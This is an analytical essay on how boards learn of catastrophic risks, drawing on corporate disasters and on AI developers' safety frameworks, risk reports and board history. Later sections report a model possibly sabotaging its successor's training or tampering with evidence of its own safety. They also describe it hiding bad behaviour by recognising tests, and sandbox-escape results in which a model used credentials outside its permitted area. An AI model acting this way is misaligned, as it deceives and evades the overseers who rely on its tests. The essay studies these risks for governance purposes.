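In 2015, three people died after some of Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream was contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and the company recalled all its products. According to VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the reports do not appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings. The board had no food safety committee, as Willkie (2019) notes, and no regular time for discussing food safety.

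Blue Bell defended itself by pointing to its safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits. A lower court dismissed the case, but Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously revived it. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) describes the decision. The judges thought that following the rules in the factory did not show that the board was monitoring safety. They considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only food. The directors later settled for $60 million.

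The minutes are imperfect evidence, since a manager could have mentioned listeria without anyone writing it down. At that stage of a case, though, the judge gives the shareholders the benefit of the doubt. The directors had also heard some good news about food safety. Economic theory suggests that good news without test results should have made them suspicious, but only if they knew the company was running tests.

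Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing staff had known that new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When this happened in a simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the shareholders' main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that safety was not a regular agenda item. Management reported on safety when it chose to, and its reports were mostly favourable. When the directors discussed the 737 MAX, they focused mainly on its production schedule and sales. They did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks after it, and attendance was optional. The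 directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The important reports never reached either board, so wording did not cause either board's failure. The obvious remedy is a committee and a fixed agenda item, which also make a board much safer from a Caremark claim. But some of the British directors whom Bryce and colleagues interviewed regarded their regular review of risk as a formality.

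### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had risk limits, stress tests and regular board updates when it failed on 10 March 2023. It had taken large deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review describes what happened to the bank's risk measurements when rates rose.

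The bank had repeatedly broken its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 management got back within the limit by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their money in the bank. In an invented example, a bank has $100 billion of securities that lose 6% of their value, or $6 billion, when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the gain is larger the longer customers leave them there. If the bank assumes that $90 billion of deposits will stay for two years, it calculates a gain of about 2%, or $1.8 billion, and a net loss of $4.2 billion. If it assumes five years, the gain is $4.5 billion and the net loss is $1.5 billion. If its limit is $3 billion, the bank can meet it by changing the assumption, without selling any securities.

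From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals. Management raised some extra funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. Its updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November, four months before the bank failed. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

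The directors had warnings from supervisors, who told the bank in May 2022 that its risk-management programme was "not effective". By the time the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. But the board often treated these as a compliance exercise, and supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022, which could have reassured directors.

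The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* conclude that Silicon Valley Bank's board lacked adequate information and did not hold managers to account. It is unclear how far better information would have helped, because the board put short-term profits first and tied executives' pay to them, with no measure of risk. As the bank's main supervisor at group level, the Federal Reserve had a reason to blame the directors, though it also criticised itself at length. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, takes a similar view of the bank's managers, finding that the bank missed early signs of market risk and removed its protection against rising rates.

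An AI company could do the same with a safety limit. If a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, the company can change the scoring, drop some questions or assume its safeguards will catch more misuse. There may be good reasons for the change, but the board can only judge them if the paper gives the result under both the old and new methods.

### The Nimrod aircraft

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The nearest equivalent to a company board was a project team at the Ministry of Defence, which had to accept or reject the safety case.

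The defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod safety case and the ministry's team wrote the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's findings, quoted in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how writing the safety case came to mean producing documents instead of analysis.

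BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, many with only a vague note that they needed further work. These hazards included the danger of fire around a hot-air duct, the one most relevant to the loss of XV230. According to the review, BAE gave the ministry the impression at meetings in 2004 that the work was finished, and did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained open. The ministry and its adviser accepted the work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

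The document's tedium had serious consequences. Its existence reassured readers, but they would have learned more from one sentence on the first page: "We have not finished assessing 40% of the hazards, including a fire risk." An AI company's board could ask for a similar statement about the company's safety tests.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles, which include being succinct, easy to understand and "document-lite". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Its acceptance doesn't show that shorter safety cases work better, and a shorter Nimrod safety case wouldn't have helped if it had still left out the unfinished work. Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million.

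### Tokyo Electric Power

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami on 11 March 2011. Almost three years earlier, some of its executives had seen a forecast of such a tsunami in a long and fairly careful briefing. Of the five cases, this one is the closest to the problem of speculative AI risk, because its central question is how good a forecast must be before directors have to act on it.

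In 2002, a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, forecast about a 20% chance, within 30 years, of a magnitude-8 earthquake with a tsunami somewhere in a wide zone that included the sea off Fukushima. The chance for the part near the plant was lower. Greens Japan's *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by a political party that supports the shareholders who later sued, summarises the forecast.

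The forecast came with many qualifications, according to a Tokyo High Court judgment. Before it was published, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected that it covered areas with no record of such earthquakes. They would have preferred not to publish it, but settled for a preface telling readers to be careful when using the numbers to plan for disasters. In 2003 the forecasters graded the reliability of their forecasts from A to D. They gave this one an A for the earthquake's size but a C, or "somewhat low", for its location and probability. None of the 18 earthquakes they graded got a lower mark for location.

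TEPCO's staff brought up the tsunami risk with top management on a Sunday morning in February 2008. The president and other senior executives had met mainly to discuss the company's response to an earthquake that had shut down another of its plants. The handout had four slides to a page, and the tsunami was on slide 12. The slide put the expected height of the largest tsunami at at least 7.7 metres, up from 5.5, and noted that a detailed study might raise it further. The next slide proposed waterproofing pumps and buildings. Nobody asked about the tsunami, and the notes of the meeting record no instructions.

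Years later, the people who had been in the room disagreed about whether the company had made a decision. The executives denied that anyone had explained the slide to them. The manager who presented it had told prosecutors that the executives had approved the plan. The High Court accepted neither version. It found that the manager did explain the slide, but only as advance notice of a subject that would come up again.

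The detailed study produced a height of 15.707 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. A TEPCO subsidiary had taken the source of an earthquake from 1896 and moved it to the place where it would affect the plant most, so the figure was a worst case for an earthquake of that kind. On 10 June 2008 staff spent more than an hour and a half explaining it to the deputy head of the nuclear division. Their papers included:

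- **The flood.** Water could stand up to 5.7 metres deep on the ground around reactors 1 to 4.
- **Expert opinion.** In a 2004 survey, seismologists on average gave 60% weight to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone, and 40% to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima.
- **Frequency.** A graph suggested that a tsunami would reach the 13-metre ground at reactor 6 once in 100,000 to a million years. The method behind the graph was still under development.
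- **The remedy.** TEPCO could build a wall about 10 metres high, or one about 3 metres high with a breakwater out at sea.
- **Other operators.** Two were already planning on the basis of the forecast, and a third meant to ask experts whether it could leave the forecast out.

This was a better report than most of those in the other cases. It gave the size of the danger, the disagreement among experts and a remedy. The height startled everyone in the room, so the report also got their attention. But the staff argued mainly that the experts reviewing the plant for the regulator would expect TEPCO to use the forecast. The lead engineer conceded that no clear grounds had been given for the forecast, though scientists could not rule it out. An executive who hears that a wall is needed to pass a review may well look for another way to pass it.

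The deputy head asked how reliable the calculation was and ordered more work, including on the permits for a breakwater, but made no decision about the wall. Management then asked an academic society to study the question, partly because the experts disagreed. Management had taken no measures against a tsunami of that height when one struck in 2011.

Further study is sensible if it could change the decision and waiting is safe. Here, one of the two available probability estimates supported waiting and the other supported acting. An analysis for TEPCO in 2004 had put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.03% over 30 years. The government's forecast of a 20% chance of an earthquake gives a figure of 3% (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60), assuming that a quarter of the earthquakes in the zone would have flooded the reactors and giving the forecast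 60% weight.

The two estimates differ by a factor of one hundred. A court later put TEPCO's losses at about 13.3 trillion yen. If a wall cost 40 billion yen and removed the whole risk, it would be worth building if the chance of the disaster were above about 0.3% (40 billion divided by 13.3 trillion). The second estimate would therefore justify the wall, but the first would not. The cost of the wall and the quarter are invented, but they show why the executives might have wanted, in good faith, to know more.

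TEPCO's executives had less excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. If waterproof doors cost 1 billion yen and halved the risk, the threshold probability for fitting them would be 1 billion divided by half of 13.3 trillion, or 0.015%, and even the lower estimate would justify them. TEPCO's staff had suggested waterproofing the buildings in February, but by June the discussion was mainly about a wall. A board that can't decide on an expensive precaution should ask which cheap ones would be worth taking on the lowest estimate it has been given.

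### Two courts on one forecast

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, or $97 billion at the time according to Fortune (2022). The sum covered 1.6 trillion yen for dismantling the plant and dealing with contaminated water, 7.1 trillion for compensating victims and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. The court found that a fifth executive had also failed in his duty, but only from July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

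Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* compares the reasoning in this case with the reasoning in the appeal. The District Court considered the forecast a credible warning. It held that the executives had a stricter duty of care than usual because an accident could do catastrophic damage, and that they breached this duty by sending the question away for study and delaying for at least two years.

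The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in June 2025. It accepted that a nuclear accident could threaten the country's survival and that operators must use the latest science to prevent one. But it held that directors owe damages only if they could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to create a duty to act. To decide that, it weighed the harm from an accident against the company's duty to supply electricity, about 23% of which came from its two Fukushima plants. It found that the forecast did not meet this standard, partly because seismologists were uncertain and partly because the government's disaster council had not used it. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports the finding that the data had given the executives no sense of urgency.

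The courts differed mainly over how to treat a weak forecast of an enormous loss. The District Court's approach is closer to the threshold formula, in which a larger loss justifies acting on a lower probability. The High Court first required the forecast to be reliable enough, and gave the size of the loss much less weight if it wasn't. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that under the High Court's approach nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, because earthquakes and tsunamis still can't be predicted. Hamabe, a law professor, argues that the executives had the information and looked for other experts who would justify a delay.

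The High Court's position has some merit, however. A duty to act on every danger that experts can't rule out would leave directors open to Pascal's mugging. The court was also considering shutting down a power station, a very expensive precaution that requires stronger evidence than fitting a door. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, from a group that opposes nuclear power, quotes the court's concern that halting the plant would affect electricity supply and prices.

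Two of the executives also faced criminal charges, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld their acquittal in March 2025. The shareholders' appeal to the same court over the 13 trillion yen was pending in July 2025, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe would probably get a grade below C, since seismologists at least had records of three similar earthquakes in the zone. If a court took the High Court's view, directors of an AI company might have no legal duty to act on such a forecast until a government adopted it, though Japanese rulings don't bind American judges. All five defendants were executives, and nobody sued TEPCO's outside directors, so the case tells us more about how managers pass on warnings than about how independent directors respond to them.

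### Hindsight and selection

Everyone who judged these warnings knew that a disaster had followed. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of such knowledge in a 1995 experiment on whether a city should pay for flood protection. Three-quarters of the people who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of the people who knew that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to have paid. Slide 12, which looks like a missed warning today, was one item in a February 2008 meeting about earthquakes.

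Inquiries also cover only the warnings that came true. Suppose that 1,000 companies each receive a warning of a 1% risk and don't act on it. About ten will have a disaster, and investigators will write ten reports about ignored warnings. Nobody will write about the other 990, though some of their boards may have read the evidence carefully and decided correctly that the precaution wasn't worth its cost.

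Poor reporting in all five cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that poor reporting causes disasters. If 80% of all companies have reporting this bad, there is about a one in three chance that five companies picked at random would all have it (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These five are also not a random sample, because they are well known partly for their bad reporting. Researchers would have to compare these companies with similar ones that had no disaster, and nobody seems to have done this.

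TEPCO's own papers offer the closest thing to a comparison, because they show that other operators read the same forecast and responded differently. Courts occasionally hear cases before anything has gone wrong. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric, for example, asked for an order to stop its directors from restarting a nuclear plant and lost, according to a judgment published by the Courts of Japan. But such cases are more about whether the plant is safe enough to run than about what the directors had read.

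Inquiries also leave out cases of needless alarm. If a frightening report leads a board to delay a safe product for a year, there is no disaster to investigate, and shareholders rarely sue. The evidence from disasters will therefore almost always favour more reporting and more caution, whether or not boards in general need them.

Despite these problems, the inquiries are reliable on who knew what and when, because hindsight doesn't change facts such as the existence of ten listeria reports or the date on which a bank altered its assumptions. They are much less reliable on whether a reasonable director would have acted.

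### The duty and AI

No Delaware court seems to have made a final ruling on how the Caremark duty applies to the oversight of AI. Akerman lawyers wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* in mid-2026 that there were still no such decisions, but that earlier cases provide a blueprint. Bafus, Bell and Grasso expect in *AI in the Boardroom* that the duty will matter most where AI is a mission-critical risk. For a company that sells little except AI models, the safety of those models is probably as central as food safety was to Blue Bell.

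In November 2026 shareholders sued Alphabet's directors in a California federal court, accusing them of ignoring "red flags" about Google's AI. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the lawsuit alleges that the company misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, which led to a "tidal wave of litigation". These are only allegations, but a ruling could be informative because courts normally judge directors by the law of the state where the company is registered, wherever the case is heard.

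The Alphabet lawsuit concerns alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law, which are a stronger basis for a Caremark claim than catastrophic risk is. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to oversee ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Releasing a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe may not break any law. A court would probably find it easier to see a red flag in a model's unauthorised access to another company's computers than in a forecast of human extinction.

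Frontier AI companies can also meet the duty's first requirement fairly easily. OpenAI's board already has a Safety and Security Committee, whereas the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing had no committee responsible for safety. The duty would not ensure that the committee's briefings were complete or that the directors understood them.

Shareholder claims against directors also do little to make directors count harm to other people, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf to recover the company's losses. If an AI model cost its developer $20 billion and everyone else $2 trillion, the claim would be for the $20 billion. Other kinds of cases address harm to the public, such as California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which targets the company rather than its directors.

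## What AI companies and laws require boards to be told

The Caremark duty requires directors to have a system for hearing about risks but lets them decide the details. AI companies set out parts of that system in their safety frameworks, the rules they publish for testing models and deciding what safeguards those models need. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since given these frameworks some legal force.

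### Who sits above management

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's business, appoints its directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can delay a release. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also lets the committee require reports from the company's leaders.

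Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group rather than sending them straight to directors. This internal group advises the company's leaders, who can also make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for the report, but the framework doesn't set dates when the committee must receive one.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, just before the company sells shares to the public, it will issue a single Class F share to an entity whose members are its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president,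 chairs the board. In the INSEAD data, boards got fuller risk reports when the chair was not an executive, so the trust's directors may have to press harder for information.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it, so directors see any staff objections as well as the conclusion.

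A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an extra commitment for special cases. The rule gives managers a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to rate the risk as low, because they can then go ahead without a vote.

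If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send that analysis to directors. Directors get quarterly updates on employees' reports of possible breaches of the policy, and they approve changes to it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, according to the change log in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

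The other four companies promised directors much less in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Google DeepMind had replaced the three internal councils named in an earlier version with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Microsoft gave named senior executives authority over risk, and Meta mentioned a leadership team. The framework of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, included no formal system for reporting risks even to senior management.

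| Company | Who chooses the directors | What the framework promises the board | Board's role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Reports if the SSC asks for them | Can reverse the leaders' decision |
| Anthropic | LTBT (majority); founders hold most votes for the rest | Risk Report every 3–6 months; quarterly updates on possible breaches | Approval needed only if the case depends on marginal risk |
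| Google | Shareholders; two founders hold about half the votes | Nothing specific | None stated |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Nothing specific | None stated |
| Microsoft | Shareholders; nobody has control | Nothing specific | None stated |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; Elon Musk holds most votes | Nothing specific | None stated |

Any of these boards could still order a delay, because company law lets directors overrule managers. But at Meta and SpaceX, the directors would be overruling the person whose votes elect them. The boards may also get good reports that no framework mentions. A written promise is still useful because directors then know what to expect. If Anthropic's board has had no Risk Report for seven months, it knows something is wrong, whereas a director of Meta can't tell from the framework whether a report is late.

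### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may"). They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%). The median score was 18%.

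On governance alone, OpenAI scored 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. On one governance criterion, reporting risk to senior management and the board, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 75%, Amazon 50% and xAI 0%.

This criterion is a poor measure of what directors are told, because it counts reports to managers the same as reports to directors. Amazon got its 50% for sending bad test results to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The reports cited for OpenAI go to its Safety Advisory Group. Of the three companies, only Anthropic had promised to send its reports on to the board. A separate criterion covers board committees that oversee risk. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic scored 25% because it had no such committee, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

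The scores measure only what companies promise in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or manage risk well and write little down. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. That framework came third. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten it and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall short, though it explained its reasons at length.

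For a board, the most serious gap is probably in how companies define acceptable risk. All 12 scored below 25% on this because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. None published figures for the probability or severity of the risks it identified. A director could not learn from any of these documents whether a 1.5% chance of a major attack is too high.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

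Under that chapter, a company should make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing its most serious risks. It should also have a senior manager who monitors those risks and doesn't run the business that creates them. For each model, it must estimate the probability and severity of serious harm and report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. Experiments have found faults in the last two. The chapter lets the company decide what to brief directors on and when.

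California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance that makes sure staff carry it out. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

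The law does not require the company to show its board these summaries or the safety team's results. At least once a quarter, however, directors must receive any disclosures employees have made through an anonymous internal channel, along with the company's responses.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. That is 0.5% of the $200 million that a three-month delay costs in the invented example, so the fine alone would seldom change a release decision. It could still affect how companies word their frameworks, since they can't be fined for breaking commitments they didn't make. Stelling and colleagues had already found xAI replacing "would" with "may" in several places during 2025, before the law passed.

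New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires companies to publish a framework that covers internal governance, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws could face a court challenge, because a presidential order of December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to contest state AI rules.

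### What "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic publishes most of what it promises to send its board about catastrophic risk, so its documents show what a director might learn. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had vetted. Everyone else can use the same model under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company gave a "low" rating to the risk from misalignment, which means the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

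One risk described in Anthropic's policy is that a model people rely on heavily will commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, this could most easily happen inside an AI company, where a model might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety. Smaller harms, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers, don't count as catastrophes in this category. Anthropic separately assesses the risk that someone will use a model to make biological weapons.

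Such break-ins still affected Anthropic's risk rating. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing cybersecurity incidents. When it released an earlier model in September, Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. A director who saw only the new rating couldn't tell whether the company thought catastrophe was more likely or was less sure of its estimate.

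The document that accompanied Mythos 5.2 mainly updates the argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), so a director who wants to check the rating has to read both. The August report alone is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and would take more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. But the report has a four-page summary near the front, which makes it much easier to use than the invented 140-page board paper.

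A short summary can also misstate the document it summarizes. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary for an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had listed the misalignment risk as "low" although the body of the document listed it as "very low". Directors who read only the summary would have got the wrong rating and could not have detected the error from the word "low" alone.

The Risk Report's case for "low" has eight main claims, most of them expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Two of these are that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose one director reads these as 10% and 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. Another director who reads them as 1% and 80% gets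 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. These readings are invented, not Anthropic's figures, but the experiments with climate reports found differences about as wide. Both directors might accept the word "low", but they would vote differently if the decision threshold were 1%.

Anthropic's argument is shortest where the risk is most speculative. After examining eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, the company spends about two pages arguing that it hasn't missed an important one, and less than a page arguing that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds both arguments unsatisfying. The weakness is common in the industry, as no company assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored above 10% for its efforts to find unknown kinds of risk.

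### When the model suspects a test

Much of the evidence for "low" comes from watching how the model behaves in tests, and Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Anthropic measured this. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated tests using tools that reveal some of a model's internal workings. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the suspicion had affected something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

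Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of the situations it treats as real, and the company tests it in 1,000 situations. If the model treats a random 43% of them as tests, 570 useful ones remain. The chance that it behaves well in all 570 is 0.99⁵⁷⁰, or about 0.3%, so the company would almost certainly see it misbehave at least once.

But the suspicion may not be random. A model that hides bad behaviour might look for signs of a test mainly in situations where it would otherwise misbehave. If it recognised every test of that kind, it would pass them all and the company would learn nothing about the danger. The 43% figure is compatible with both random and selective suspicion, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

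*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests with deliberately weakened barriers, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This drop looks reassuring. The rise in the model's suspicion that it is being tested seems too small to explain it, unless the model is especially good at recognising this kind of test. Researchers could check by comparing scenarios in which it did and didn't suspect a test.

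Outside reviewers also give directors some help. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger, tentatively accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that misalignment risk "remains 'low'". Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the company's rating of the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much. Anthropic's threshold for that risk is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Shortly before the release, the independent evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

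The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Still, an estimate so close to the threshold deserves a director's attention, because crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it had cut important information.

METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 itself and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR received no payment for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text. A board could ask for METR's first draft to check whether Anthropic had softened the summary. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

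### Whether boards can do the job at all

After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, argued that even good boards can't handle catastrophic AI risk. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (2023) summarises his argument. In his view, if AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a board to "pull the plug", however much its directors care about safety. Before then, investors and executives will push the company towards profit, which he calls "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. He knows of no company structure that reliably prevents it.

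Tallarita argues that making directors independent isn't enough, because having less reason to favour profit doesn't give them a reason to pursue safety. Companies would also need to give directors incentives to do so, and perhaps subject their decisions to outside scrutiny. Tallarita also recommends "cognitive distance", which means having directors who see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little cognitive distance because so many of its members were AI experts. The next board, which had more conventional business people, may have had too little as well.

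Anthropic's policy partly supports the case for government action. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations by itself. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moves. It concludes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every leading developer's case for safety. A sceptic could also see the change as amoral drift, since it leaves Anthropic freer to keep up with its rivals.

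Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help in a transitional period. A stronger reply is that regulation and boards make each other more useful. Suppose a $200 million delay would reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, but would add 0.6 points by letting a careless rival get ahead. The board should then release the model without delay, even if its directors care only about safety. If a law held the rival to the same standard, the added risk would largely disappear. The delay would then be worthwhile, because it needs to reduce the risk by only 0.1 points to justify its cost.

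Regulators also depend on people inside the company, because SB 53 and the EU's code mostly require developers to assess their own models and report the results. A government office that receives a summary has little time to question it before a release. Directors can question the engineers directly and can hold a model back without having to show that it breaks any law. They can also restrict how the company uses a model internally, where the public cannot notice a problem.

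A regulator can rely on a company's board only if directors get more information than the public does. Stelling and colleagues think today's frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account. The regulator should therefore ask to see the papers directors had before a release, and find out whether anyone asked about them.

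## How OpenAI's board has been informed, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's boardroom than about any other AI company's, because its directors once dismissed the chief executive and several lawsuits have followed. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Some is sworn testimony and some comes from company announcements, but much comes from anonymous employees or people on one side of a bitter dispute.

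### What former directors say they didn't hear

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts how staff and the lead investor, Microsoft, pressed the board to rehire him. The board rehired him within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left.

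Helen Toner, a former director, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had warned the board about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and that directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

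Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, and fellow director Larry Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their reply does little to contradict Toner, but it explains why managers might not have thought the launch worth mentioning. The directors could have missed ChatGPT because someone classed it as a minor release, without anyone hiding it from them.

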